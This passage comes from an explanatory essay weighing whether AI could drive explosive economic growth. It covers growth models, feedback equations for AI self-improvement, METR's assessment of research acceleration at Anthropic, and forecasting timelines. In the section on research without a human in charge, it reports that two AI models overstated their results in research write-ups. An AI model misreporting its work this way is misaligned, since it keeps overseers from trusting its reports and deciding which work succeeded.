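where *y* is world output, *s* is now a constant that sets the overall pace, and *δ* covers steady influences such as wear and tear. *B* measures how growth depends on the size of the economy. If *B* is zero, size makes no difference, and if it is positive, larger economies grow faster. Roodman's estimate is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the first term by about 46%.

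The random shocks represent events such as plagues and lucky inventions, and their effects carry forward. An early plague, for example, delays everything that comes after it. Including these shocks lets Roodman calculate a range of possible futures. For futures starting from 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69.

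Roodman doesn't believe the prediction, but he reads it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest. He considers AI the most plausible cause of another great acceleration. When he added natural resources to a related model, the boom used them up and output collapsed.

Roodman also checked the model by fitting it only to the data before a given date and comparing its forecast with what happened next. World output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecasts, and output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th. The four values since 1990 were all at low percentiles. The model's growth forecasts were too low for the Industrial Revolution and too high for recent decades. Its median forecast for growth in 2020 was about 7%, roughly twice the average of the previous twenty years.

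This pattern of errors supports a different reading of history, in which growth was low and roughly constant for thousands of years, rose once in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, and stayed at its new level. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) compares this account with smooth acceleration. Roodman replied in the discussion under the paper that Garfinkel mainly tests and rejects a *B* of 1, whereas any value above zero is enough for growth to accelerate. The mathematical point is correct, but it doesn't settle whether the acceleration was gradual or came all at once.

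The early data are too poor to show whether growth accelerated before 1600. Davidson reports that when Roodman moved the data points to the top and then the bottom of their plausible ranges, the median predicted date of explosive growth changed by less than five years. But Davidson also concedes that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600, as Garfinkel's account requires. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

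Davidson points out that anyone who prefers the single-step account still has to explain why there could not be another step. This is fair, but it is a weak reason to expect one soon, because there have been only two such steps in about 10,000 years, even counting the agricultural revolution.

The steady growth of the richest countries is harder to reconcile with Roodman's curve. World output has grown quickly since 1950 partly because poorer countries were catching up. Davidson finds little sign that growth in the richest countries has accelerated since about 1900, while their economies became 10 to 15 times larger. When Roodman fitted his model to income per person in France, every value after 1870 fell below the median forecast.

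Davidson attributes the end of accelerating growth to falling birth rates. If he is right, the recent record is not evidence against explosive growth in an economy with machine workers. A rival explanation is that research became much harder in the twentieth century. Davidson tested this with several growth models and found that growth would have kept accelerating if population had kept rising with output, even with research as hard as it was. The result favours his account, but it relies on the same family of models that critics doubt.

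Roodman adds that steady growth is itself hard to explain. Most models produce it only if some quantity has exactly the right value. American income per person also grew steadily even as population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s.

Davidson built a variant of Roodman's model to see how much the recent record should matter. It starts from today's growth rate, and each time output grows by 60%, it multiplies the rate by a factor drawn at random from past changes, with recent ones more likely. The median date of explosive growth moves from 2043 to 2093, though another appendix of the same report puts it at 2082. The variant also gives a 15% chance that explosive growth never comes. The forecast is not a good guide to timing, because one reasonable change moves it by four or five decades.

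### How Davidson reached 30%

Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at no less than 10%, and an appendix gives his best guess as about 30%. Explosive growth here means that income per person grows by over 30% a year for more than ten years.

The first is a 45% chance that by 2080 there will be a "virtual worker", AI that can do anything a top professional could do remotely. Davidson chose 2080 to leave two decades for growth to build up. He gave 70% of the weight to his colleague Ajeya Cotra's estimate of when the necessary computing power will become affordable, after adjusting it down to a probability of about 50%. He split the rest equally between a survey of AI researchers, at about 45%, and his own comparison with earlier technologies, at 15%.

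The second is an 80% chance that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth. Davidson began with 80% confidence in theories where new ideas drive growth. He raised this to 90% because some rival theories give the same result, then subtracted ten points because an economy in which machines can replace people might not follow any of these theories.

The third is a 75% chance that no unexpected bottleneck prevents explosive growth. Davidson says he researched this question very little. Multiplying the three gives 27%, and a small allowance for explosive growth from other causes brings the total to about 28%.

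Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth at 30%, but says he might have answered anything from 15% to 60% on a different day. He considered growth below 1.5% a year the most likely outcome, at about 40%. Erdil and Besiroglu describe the 30% as the chance of explosive growth if advanced AI arrives, but Davidson puts that chance at 60%.

### Nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how likely each of nine objections is to prevent explosive growth if AI can do most or all jobs. They express these estimates as verbal ratings, each corresponding to a range of probabilities.

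| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation holds AI back | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | 10–33% |
| Automation is spread over many decades | 10–33% |
| AI is too hard to control for wide use | 10–33% |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | 1–10% |
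| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10% |
| Physical laws limit production | 1–10% |

They accept that governments could restrict large training runs, ban AI from certain jobs or limit the data that companies may use. But better software keeps reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability, so enforcing a ban would require more and more surveillance, and the rewards for breaking it would be enormous. Their historical example is Britain, which tried to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country from the 1780s to the 1840s but failed to prevent smugglers from getting them out.

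The example shows that a country has trouble keeping a useful technology from its rivals, but countries can still restrict the technology at home, as many have done with nuclear power. Erdil and Besiroglu think nuclear weapons are the better comparison, because AI offers military as well as economic advantages. If they are right, a few permissive countries could be enough, though each would need access to chips, energy and materials.

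The paper considers how soon energy and land would limit growth. The solar energy reaching the Earth is about a thousand times the energy people use, and buildings and cities cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. Without any gains in efficiency, land would allow output to grow about 67-fold, enough for 16 years of growth at 30%. These limits therefore permit only a short explosion. The estimates cover the energy and land available, not how quickly anyone could build the power stations.

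The second problem is investment. China sustained growth of about 10% a year and at times reached 15%, so explosive growth would require about twice the fastest pace on record. Erdil and Besiroglu consider that pace achievable if AI does much of the construction, and they find that growth falls only slightly if it takes a few years to turn savings into finished equipment. But China was catching up with richer economies, whereas an AI-driven economy would also have to design new kinds of factories and power stations.

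Slow automation could prevent explosive growth even if no resource runs out. If output rose ten-thousandfold over 80 years, it would grow by only about 12% a year. But Erdil and Besiroglu think the longest plausible delay between the first large economic effects and full automation is 30 to 40 years, and the same rise over 35 years would mean growth of 30% a year.

If the nine objections were independent, the chance that all of them fail would be between 9% and 57%, depending on where in each range the true value lies. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are correlated, because AI that could overcome one obstacle would probably overcome others. They conclude that explosive growth is about as likely as not, which on their scale means 33% to 66%, and call anything under 20% unreasonably low. In their introduction, they also give about even odds that automation and explosive growth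 will both happen this century. These estimates are consistent only if such AI is nearly certain to arrive or if "even" is very approximate.

Erdil and Besiroglu warn against high confidence in either direction, because the forecast applies growth models to conditions in which economists haven't tested them. Every economy in the data relied on human workers. Many different models predict explosive growth, but they don't provide independent evidence, since most assume that once spending can increase the supply of labour, nothing else of comparable importance is in fixed supply. Davidson's deduction of ten percentage points for this problem seems small.

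### Where the argument needs the capability trends

The argument so far does not depend on any test of an AI system. Davidson published his report in 2021, two years before GPT-4, and none of his three sources for the date of a virtual worker was a trend in benchmark scores. Progress measured since then bears mainly on his first number, the probability of a virtual worker by 2080. Someone who now puts that at 90% and accepts the rest of Davidson's estimate should put the probability of explosive growth at about 54%. Better test scores alone are no reason to change the other two numbers, 80% and 75%, which concern the economy.

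The tests also cover only part of the work that machines would have to do for the argument to hold. METR's tasks involve software, and a virtual worker by definition works remotely. Davidson concluded that explosive growth would need rapid automation across production, research and the introduction of new technology, including a great deal of physical work. He believes that virtual workers would quickly develop the necessary robots, but his report doesn't give the reasons. The capability trends in the previous section can't supply them, because none of those trends measures robots.

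Cost is another gap, at least for the version of the argument without new technology. The median OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year, which is 40 times the $15,000 that Erdil and Besiroglu assumed for an AI worker. The comparison is rough, since those agents may do the work of several people and list prices include a profit. If chip prices halved every two and a half years, that alone would take about 13 years to close a fortyfold gap.

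## The case that AI will speed up its own development

The argument from machine workers leaves open when such machines will exist and what they will cost. Both depend on how fast AI improves, and AI might speed this up by doing AI research, nearly all of which happens on computers. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design its own successor, which could then design another. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

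Modern versions of the argument start earlier, with AI that does only part of the research. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of a compressed century relies partly on this feedback, and Davidson has helped build several models of how it might work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an intelligence explosion happens in that year. METR, in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, notes that some economic models predict progress within months that would take many years at the current rate.

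Software research could speed up its own progress faster than other research because its results are easy to copy. An AI company that halves the computation its models need can run twice as many AI systems doing research on the chips it already owns, while a carmaker that designs a better engine still has to build each one.

### The feedback equation

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives the condition for self-sustaining feedback from an equation that Jones introduced in 1995 to describe research in general:

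d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

*A* is the efficiency of AI, meaning how much research each unit of computing power does, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it improves. *L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is the productivity of each researcher. *λ*, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If *λ* is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 62%. *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. It plays the same role as *φ* in Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, where *β* meant something else.

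Once AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the computing power *C* multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it, so *L* = *C* × *A*. Substituting this gives

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*)

and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency, *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(*λ*−*β*). With *C* fixed, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(*λ*−*β*). Growth therefore speeds up if *λ* is larger than *β*, stays exponential if they are equal and slows down if *λ* is smaller. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, and the outcome depends on whether their extra work outweighs the greater difficulty of the next discovery.

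Suppose that *λ* is 0.7, that *C* never changes and that the first doubling takes a year.

| *β* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.9 | 13.8 months | 3.5 years | 20 years |

Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold gain in efficiency. With *β* at 0.5, AI reaches that gain in under six years, and progress is then more than three times as fast as at the start. With *β* at 0.9, AI eventually becomes just as efficient, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

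This slow case assumes that computing power stays fixed. If computing power grew by 10% a year, the same values of *λ* and *β* would let efficiency grow by about 40% a year indefinitely. Fully automated research could therefore sustain rapid progress without an explosion, as long as companies kept adding computers.

In the fast case, the equation makes efficiency infinite after 7.7 years. Ord argues that the curve must bend before then because each cycle takes time, since researchers have to train and test a new system before it can contribute. He calls this time the generation time, and shows that efficiency can't become infinite by any date unless it shrinks towards zero. In the example, the thirtieth doubling would take less than a week. Ord also finds equations between the two extremes, in which efficiency grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite.

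The equation describes a company gaining more and more AI researchers of the same quality, which Ord calls an efficiency explosion. It leaves out the possibility that the researchers also become more intelligent, so he regards it as something of a lower bound.

### Does AI research pay back fast enough?

The condition is equivalent to *λ*/*β* > 1. With a fixed stock of chips, Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of 0.32 for the whole American economy would be far too low to meet it. The returns to effort in AI research would have to be more than three times as high as in research generally.

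AI may speed up its own development. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026), gathers estimates from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, with two for computer vision at about 1.2. Most of the estimates' ranges include 1.

Tadepalli thinks the usual equation is too optimistic in another way, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) avoid part of this problem by assuming from the start that AI does research as well as a person, and by using *A* to measure only its computational efficiency. But their model can't describe the years before AI reaches that level, which are the years we have data on.

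Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is the amount of work that AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of tasks it can do at all. *A* now stands for the general level of AI technology. When it rises by 1%, efficiency rises by *η*% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by *μ*%. An explosion requires both

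*λη* > *β* and *λμ* > (1 − *σ*)*β*

where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily more of one research task makes up for less of another. If *η* is 1, the efficiency condition is the same as Ord's.

Greater efficiency alone is not enough, because the tasks left to people limit the pace of progress. A company with a million AI programmers would still have to wait for the few people who can choose a good experiment. Greater capability alone is also not enough, because if AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work and the number of AI researchers never grows. In this model, AI never has to take over every task, provided that the share of tasks left to people shrinks fast enough.

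Tadepalli tests whether the conditions hold by comparing recent progress with the growth of research effort. AI efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year, while staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold. Each doubling of effort has therefore produced 1.07 doublings of efficiency, barely more than the one required. Each doubling of effort has also produced 3.45 doublings of capability.

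The capability estimate comes from METR's time horizon. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. He attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to computing power, and he takes the spread of task lengths from 96 tasks in METR's suite. On these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the research that people still do.

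All the inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations from their plausible ranges. Both conditions for an explosion held in 49% of them. In another 37%, AI's capability grew fast enough but its efficiency didn't. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it reflects the ranges he chose. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. None of the fifth of combinations with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

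Both of Tadepalli's estimates could easily be too high. METR chose its tasks for testing, and their lengths may have little to do with how researchers spend their days. The efficiency estimate counts only staff as research effort, although experiments also need computing power, which has grown much faster. If staff and training compute counted equally, the return on effort would fall from 1.07 to about 0.78, which is below the line. But the measure of efficiency that best fits his definition, the falling cost of achieving a fixed score on a science test, would raise the return to 1.36. The historical data don't show which side of the line AI research is on.

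### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence that the feedback has begun comes from METR's study of one company, Anthropic. METR, which took no payment, had the equivalent of about two and a half people working there full time for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

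The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. METR's 95% confidence interval for this 1.9-fold speed-up is 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR also considers evidence other than the scores in its overall judgement. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic is probably improving its models on clearly specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

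When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considers possible. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the change, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case Anthropic's record is the more trustworthy one. Which explanation is right matters a great deal to a forecast, but the published evidence can't show which it is.

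METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. Other changes probably played a large part in late 2025, though not faster growth in training compute. People still direct the work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

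The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, staff with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what they had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and one person's productivity is not the same as the company's pace of progress. Even if the answers were accurate, a twelvefold gain for individuals would have produced only about a twofold gain in progress.

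Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) argues that this implies researchers were more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree, and equal quality is a strong assumption.

Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. 凤凰网 notes that this included the specific evidence for ruling out training compute. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the removals make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends the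 cuts, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

There is still some reason to trust METR, since it was willing to criticize its host, Anthropic. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

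Even a reliable estimate of a twofold speedup would not show that *λ* exceeds *β*. A company could double its pace once by giving every researcher a good assistant, then stay at that pace. An explosion requires each improvement to raise the pace again without more chips or staff, and Anthropic had more of both every year. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it is not confident in the result.

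### A steeper line or a single jump

A sudden improvement can look like faster growth for a while. If a company releases one unusually good model and then returns to its old pace, a line through the scores before and after the release will be steeper than the old trend. thezvi acknowledges that someone looking only at public models could conclude that capabilities jumped with Claude Mythos Preview in April, with no lasting change in the rate of improvement.

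thezvi's answer is that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. METR examined three that finished training between July and October, and including the newest models raised Anthropic's own published estimate of the speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9. If there had been only a jump, later models should have fallen back towards the old slope, which would have lowered the estimate.

This counts against the single jump, but the record is short, with only three models over about three months, all from the company with the most striking results. Epoch AI's index of public models shows nothing similar. In August, the best of them was slightly below a trend line that began in 2024. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that the two indices differ because Anthropic's contains more programming and agent tasks, while progress at the top of Epoch AI's range depends more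 on mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's more closely, because programming agents matter more for starting the feedback. That is sensible for predicting AI research, but it also means that the fastest measured progress is in one of the narrowest sets of skills.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project brought its forecast forward sharply. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI now speeds up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times the historical rate. Crediting AI with 80% of a 90% increase gives about the same figure. The estimate puts the real world about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

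The group's main milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which a company has once it would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best researchers without AI. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. By November every author thought it likely in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

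| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Group's own model, filtered to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks in the table, because several of the methods use Anthropic's figures or the opinions of people who work with AI. The last row has a further weakness. In August, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. They call this a failure of the model and say they could not establish the cause. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which fits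 the model to the new data but does not improve it.

Earlier updates show how much these dates depend on judgement. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast an earlier milestone, at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to program. Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he had cut the 80% time horizon he thought necessary from three years of human work to one. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had come to doubt that any finite horizon corresponds to that milestone, and without a known threshold, even a steady trend can't be extrapolated to a date.

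A simplified, eight-parameter version of the AI Futures model, which Kwa published in February, gave a much later date. It predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research around 2032, as listed in METR's *Notes*. The model predates the assessment of Anthropic, and newer data might well bring its date forward. Naam disputes the forecasts with evidence from work inside OpenAI and Google. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict.

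The difference between 2027 and 2032 is unimportant for a claim about the next hundred years. But if AI progress exploded within a few years, forecasts based on present trends would be much too low. It therefore matters how well AI does when it has to come up with research ideas as well as carry them out.

### Research without a human in charge

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested whether AI could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the human method, achieved 15% and 2% of its gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are a poor test of invention.

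The overstated write-ups may be as serious a problem as the low scores. A company that runs thousands of automated projects needs to know which ones worked. If people have to check every project, checking becomes one of the human tasks that, in Tadepalli's model, hold back the rest of the work.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers judged the results and rejected both. METR heard something similar at Anthropic, where AI does much of the work but isn't trusted to run it.

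These tests were small, covering one invention and two questions, and used weaker models than Anthropic was using internally by October. They don't contradict METR's finding, because an assistant can double researchers' pace without being able to invent anything itself. But they count against forecasts that treat the speed-up so far as the beginning of full automation. AI's contribution to date seems to come mostly from writing code and running experiments, and the rest of research may take much longer to automate. Tadepalli instead assumes that each doubling of the time horizon removes the same fraction of the remaining human work.

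### What faster AI research would do to the economy

The most direct effect would be cheaper AI workers. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has recently improved 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, efficiency gains alone would take about four years to close the fortyfold gap between what OpenAI's agents cost and what Erdil and Besiroglu assumed. AI's help with research could shorten that time. Companies may not end up spending less, though, because so far they have responded to better agents by running many more of them.

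Faster research would also bring forward whatever AI will eventually be able to do. If a virtual worker is possible, ten years of research at twice today's pace would bring it as close as twenty years at today's pace. This strengthens the weakest part of the argument from machine workers, which is when they would arrive.

This feedback doesn't make the rest of the economy grow at the same rate. *A* in the feedback equation is the efficiency of software, so a thousandfold rise in it means a thousand times as much AI research per chip, not a thousand times as many houses or even drugs. The effect on robots is harder to judge, because better AI would help to design and control them, but building them in large numbers needs factories, and the fast case in the table assumes no wait for factories.

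Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek treat AI as one sector in a network, in which discoveries in one field raise the productivity of research in others. For instance, if AI speeds up chip design and better chips speed up AI, the loop could sustain itself even where software research alone would slow down. In their approach, the outcome depends on how strongly the sectors help one another and how quickly automation spreads through them, and tests of AI systems measure neither of these.

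A software explosion could also affect the economy long after it ended. Suppose AI improves a thousandfold in six years and then stops improving, because the remaining ideas are too hard to find or the time between generations can't shrink any further. The economy would spend decades finding uses for the resulting AI. If that AI could do nearly any job, the conditions for explosive growth would exist. The gain would instead be a large one-time rise in the level of output if the AI excelled at programming and mathematics but still needed people for much other work.

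## The case that tasks AI cannot do will hold growth down

If AI comes to excel at programming and mathematics while people still do much of the other work, the size of the gain depends on how essential that other work is to production. Charles Jones thinks it is highly essential. A phone company has to design, make, market and sell its phone and look after its customers, and failure at any one of these can wipe out most of the value of the rest. Jones also cites the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed. He calls steps and parts like these weak links. Making 17 of a chain's 20 links infinitely strong may hardly strengthen the chain, because it still breaks at one of the other three.

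In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said we should stop training radiologists. Ten years later there are more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones argues that this is because radiologists do more than read scans. When software speeds up one part of a job, the other parts can become more valuable.

### How easily tasks replace one another

How much the weak links matter depends on *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to the rest and *σ* is 2, firms buy about 20% more of it, so they spend more on it. If *σ* is 0.5, they buy only about 5% more, so their spending on it falls by about 5%. If *σ* is zero, production requires tasks in fixed proportions, so more of one task can't make up for a shortage of another.

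When *σ* is below one, the tasks that improve slowly take up a growing share of total cost as other tasks get cheaper. Eventually they make up nearly all of the cost, and further progress on the other tasks saves almost nothing. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

Jones and Tonetti see this pattern in computers. The share of American business income that went to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0%. Firms now have far more computing power but spend a smaller share of their income on it. The data predate most of the spending on AI data centres, so they don't show whether AI chips will follow the same course.

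Estimates of *σ* are indirect. Economists have mostly measured how easily capital replaces labour, and the results Jones and Tonetti cite range from 0.3 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits on *σ*, because firms can also respond to higher wages by automating more tasks, which makes capital look like a better substitute than it is within a fixed set of tasks. They use 0.3. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use 0.5 and note that estimates range from below one to above one.

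All these numbers come from how firms responded to past price changes. Over a century, firms could also redesign their products to need less of whatever work is scarce, so *σ* might be higher in the long run.

### The ceiling on output

A standard equation for an economy with many tasks is

*Y* = [average of *y*^(−(1−*σ*)/*σ*)]^(−*σ*/(1−*σ*))

where *Y* is output, *y* is the amount of each task, and every task matters equally. At the start, let every *y* equal 1, so that *Y* is also 1. With *σ* below one, the exponent on *y* is negative, which means that a task available in enormous quantities adds almost nothing to the average.

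Now suppose that a share *f* of the tasks becomes free and unlimited. Those tasks add zero, so the average falls from 1 to 1 − *f*. If workers stay put on the remaining tasks and nobody joins them, output rises to

(1 − *f*)^(−*σ*/(1−*σ*))

If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks instead, each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − *f*) times as many people. Output rises by that factor too, and the ceiling becomes

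(1 − *f*)^(−1/(1−*σ*))

With *σ* at 0.5 and half of all tasks free, output doubles if workers stay in their current tasks and quadruples if they move to the remaining ones. Further progress on the free tasks cannot raise output beyond that.

| Share of tasks that becomes free | *σ* = 0.3, workers stay | *σ* = 0.3, workers move | *σ* = 0.5, workers stay | *σ* = 0.5, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
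| 50% | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 27 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 7 times | 720 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The formula limits how far output can rise but not how quickly. A fourfold gain adds growth of about 15% a year if it takes ten years, and 2.8% a year if it takes fifty. In both cases the extra growth then stops.

Over a century, most displaced workers, or at least their children, could move to other work, so the columns where workers move are more relevant. In those columns, the limit on income gains is low when machines do half of all tasks and very high when they do nearly all of them. For AI to multiply incomes 17-fold on top of the old trend, which would match all American growth from 1870 to 2014, machines would have to take over 76% of tasks if *σ* is 0.5, or 86% if it is 0.3. These figures are minimums because they assume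 AI is free, while real AI needs chips and electricity.

Jones and Tonetti apply the version in which workers do not move to other tasks, using each task's share of GDP in place of *f*. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% if *σ* is 0.5, and by less than 1% if *σ* is 0.3. These estimates cover only what software does now. If cheap software also took over work that people do, *f* would rise, and so would the maximum gain in GDP.

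Their more ambitious example is all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. With *σ* at 0.3, doing all of it at no cost would raise GDP by only about 18%. But this calculation leaves every displaced office worker idle. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and doubled that workforce, the same equation gives a gain of about 48% with no extra capital, or 100% with *σ* at 0.5.

### Seventy years of automation

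Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had already applied this reasoning to AI, in a model where machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. AI could in principle generate ideas without people, but according to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), growth in the model remains tied to whatever is hard to improve. Growth can explode only once machines do every task. The model assumed that automation follows a fixed path and that machines never get better at any given task. Jones and Tonetti dropped both assumptions and fitted their model to American data.

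In their account, a firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a person, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the person hardly does. They estimate that since 1950 machines in American private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have. If firms had automated nothing new after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened.

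No statistical office records which tasks are automated, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The share of tasks left to people therefore fell by about 1.7% a year.

The results depend heavily on that measurement. If people lost tasks at half that rate, machines' minimum advantage would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The main estimates have also changed between drafts. An earlier version by Jones and Tonetti put the advantage at 5 points or more, and Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February talk, attributed about half of past growth to automation. The claim that growth came from moving work to machines that keep improving is plausible, but the estimated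 rates are rough.

### Slow acceleration

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. If automation continues its historical pattern, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be at constant growth. An earlier version had output just 4% higher by 2040. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the gap between such figures and AI companies' expectations to the assumption of weak links.

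Jones and Tonetti ran this simulation three times: with 3% of tasks left to people forever, with a human share that shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and with full automation. The three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years. Slow growth until late in the century would therefore be very weak evidence about whether machines will eventually do every task.

In their faster scenario, machines in every industry improve as quickly as those in the computer industry. Annual growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) discusses newer results in which growth reaches 13% by 2040 and *σ* is lower, at 0.2.

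Whether growth eventually explodes in the middle case, where the human share shrinks towards zero, depends on a single number. Jones and Tonetti approximate it as

*Φ* ≈ (*h* + *x*/(1 − *σ*)) / *g*

where *h* is how fast people improve at their tasks, *x* is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and *g* is the initial growth of total output. Growth explodes if *Φ* is above 1. With *h* at 0.5%, *x* at 1.7%, *g* at 3% and *σ* at 0.3, *Φ* is just below 1. The computer industry's numbers give about 2.

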